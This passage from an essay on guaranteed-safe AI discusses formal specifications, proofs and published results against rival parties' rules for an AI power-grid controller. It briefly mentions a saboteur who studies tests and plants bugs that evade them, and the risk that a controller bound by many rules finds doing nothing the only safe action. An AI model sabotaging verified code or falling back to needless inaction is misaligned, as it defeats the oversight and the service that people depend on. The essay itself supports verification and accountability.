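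A formal rule also lets outsiders show that the company has broken it. Anyone with a reliable record of when the power was on can check by computer whether a cut lasted more than four hours, without asking the company what it meant. There is some evidence from software that formal rules catch faults that other methods miss. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* presents real bugs where a formal specification distinguished the faulty code from the corrected version but the project's own tests could not. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) argues that a formal specification is the defence against a saboteur who studies the tests and plants a bug that evades them. This works only for behaviour that the specification covers, so a saboteur who has read the four-hour rule could cut the power for three hours and fifty minutes without breaking it.

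Breaches of a limit on probability are harder to show. If the rule caps the chance of a cut at one in a thousand per year, a cut in the first year doesn't prove that the company broke it. At that rate, if the years are independent, the chance of at least one cut in ten years is about 1 in 100, and of cuts in two or more of those years about 1 in 22,000. A second cut would be very strong evidence that something in the model or the controller was wrong, but the patient might die before it happened. The regulator should therefore announce in advance how many events will trigger an investigation, and for harms this serious one is probably enough.

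Formal rules are also easier to revise. If the regulator shortens the limit to three hours, the company can rerun the verifier to see whether the current controller passes. Dalrymple and colleagues expect each new check to take fewer resources once the specifications and methods exist.

Fonseca and colleagues' seven-line change suggests another use, which they call negative testing. Testers deliberately damage a system and see whether it still passes verification. If it does, the specification fails to require something the system used to do. A patients' group could use the same idea without reading any formulas. It could ask the engineers to build a harmful controller, such as one that cuts off homes with oxygen equipment for three hours every evening, and run the verifier on it. If the controller passes, the group has found a harm the specification allows before anyone has suffered it.

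A proof can give the four-hour limit an authority it hasn't earned. The company will probably advertise its controller as "mathematically proven safe". A patient who objects to the limit then seems to be disputing mathematics, when she is disputing the regulator's choice. Officials may also hesitate to reopen a rule once a company has spent money proving that its controller complies. VIPER shows how easily advertising can omit the conditions on a laboratory's proof, although it is only one case and its buyers were engineers. It is unclear how strongly a proof would sway the public or a court.

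On balance, this danger is a reason to be stricter about announcements rather than to avoid formal rules. A vague rule also favours whoever interprets it, and on a grid that is usually the company. The announcement should include the full claim, with the conditions it depends on, and list the groups that asked for a stricter rule and didn't get it. The company should also publish its estimates of the model error and of the uncovered harm for each group next to the proved bound. These estimates will be rough, but publishing "one in a million" alone would be far more misleading.

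### Proofs against rival specifications

The regulator could also avoid relying on a single disputed rule. Each party would write its own specification, the verifier would check the controller against each one separately, and the company would publish all the results. This fits within the definition of guaranteed-safe AI, since Dalrymple and colleagues allow a set of specifications instead of just one. For the grid, the published list might look like this:

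| Specification | Requested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No cut over four hours to a home with medical equipment | Company | Proved |
| No cut over two hours to such a home | Patients | Fails, with an example of an evening that breaks it |
| No cut over three hours to a cold store | Food wholesalers | Proved |
| No street cut off more than twice in a week | Residents | Undecided |

"Undecided" means the verifier ran out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample. The company shouldn't list such a case as a pass or a failure.

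If engineers can change the controller so that it passes the patients' test, the proof would limit cuts of between two and four hours, and these would no longer count as uncovered harm. Suppose the oxygen user's uncovered harm then falls to one in 2,000, which allows for a faulty cylinder. With the same proved bound and model error, her total falls from 1.1% to about 0.15%.

A bare pass or fail can hide how close a controller came. Parties may also game the list of specifications. One might demand something impossible to make the company look bad, and the company might add easy specifications until a single failure is listed among 40 passes. Publishing the strictest limit that the verifier can prove for each party would help. If a two-hour limit fails but a limit of two hours and ten minutes holds, the patient can see that a slightly larger cylinder would solve her problem, which it wouldn't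 if every limit under four hours failed.

This approach works well when one controller can satisfy everybody. Sometimes meeting one rule also meets another, as when a controller that never cuts a home off for more than two hours also meets the four-hour rule. In other cases the specifications cover different things, such as homes and cold stores, and the grid has enough spare power for both. The chance that the controller breaks at least one rule is then no more than the sum of the limits proved for each, so if five rules each have a proven limit of one in a million, the overall chance is at most five in a million. The parties don't have to agree on why the controller is acceptable.

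It fails when the specifications exclude one another. Suppose that in one year out of a hundred there is a shortage in which the controller must cut off either the patient's street or a factory. However it chooses, the two yearly risks satisfy:

```
risk to the street + risk to the factory ≥ 0.01
```

If both demand a risk of at most 0.001, no controller can satisfy them, because the two risks must add up to at least 0.01. If the street gets its 0.001, the factory must accept at least 0.009. A verifier may be able to prove that the two demands are incompatible, and the company should publish that proof too, so that people stop looking for a better controller and consider changing the grid. A large battery that covered nine shortages in ten would lower the minimum sum to 0.001, and a controller could then meet both demands.

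Commenters on the guaranteed-safe AI proposal raised a related worry that if a system must satisfy many specifications at once, its only safe action may be to do nothing. One defender of the approach agreed that this was the most likely way for it to fail. Doing nothing may be tolerable for a robot that installs solar panels, but a grid controller must act during a shortage, because the whole grid can collapse if no one is disconnected.

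Reporting a separate result for each party is less misleading than combining the results into one score. The definition also allows a *distribution* over specifications, so the conflict could be handled by giving each specification a weight. But if the patients' rule had a weight of 5%, a controller that met every other rule and always broke theirs would score 95%. That would look like a high level of safety, when it would only reflect how little weight the patients received.

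When the demands do conflict, somebody with authority still has to choose between them, because the list of results doesn't settle which should prevail. But the list does show the oxygen user what she has lost and what would make up for it. The company has proved that cuts to her home will almost certainly last less than four hours. If it also gives her a cylinder that lasts five hours and replaces it promptly after each cut, that limit will be enough to prevent most of the harm the proof didn't cover before.
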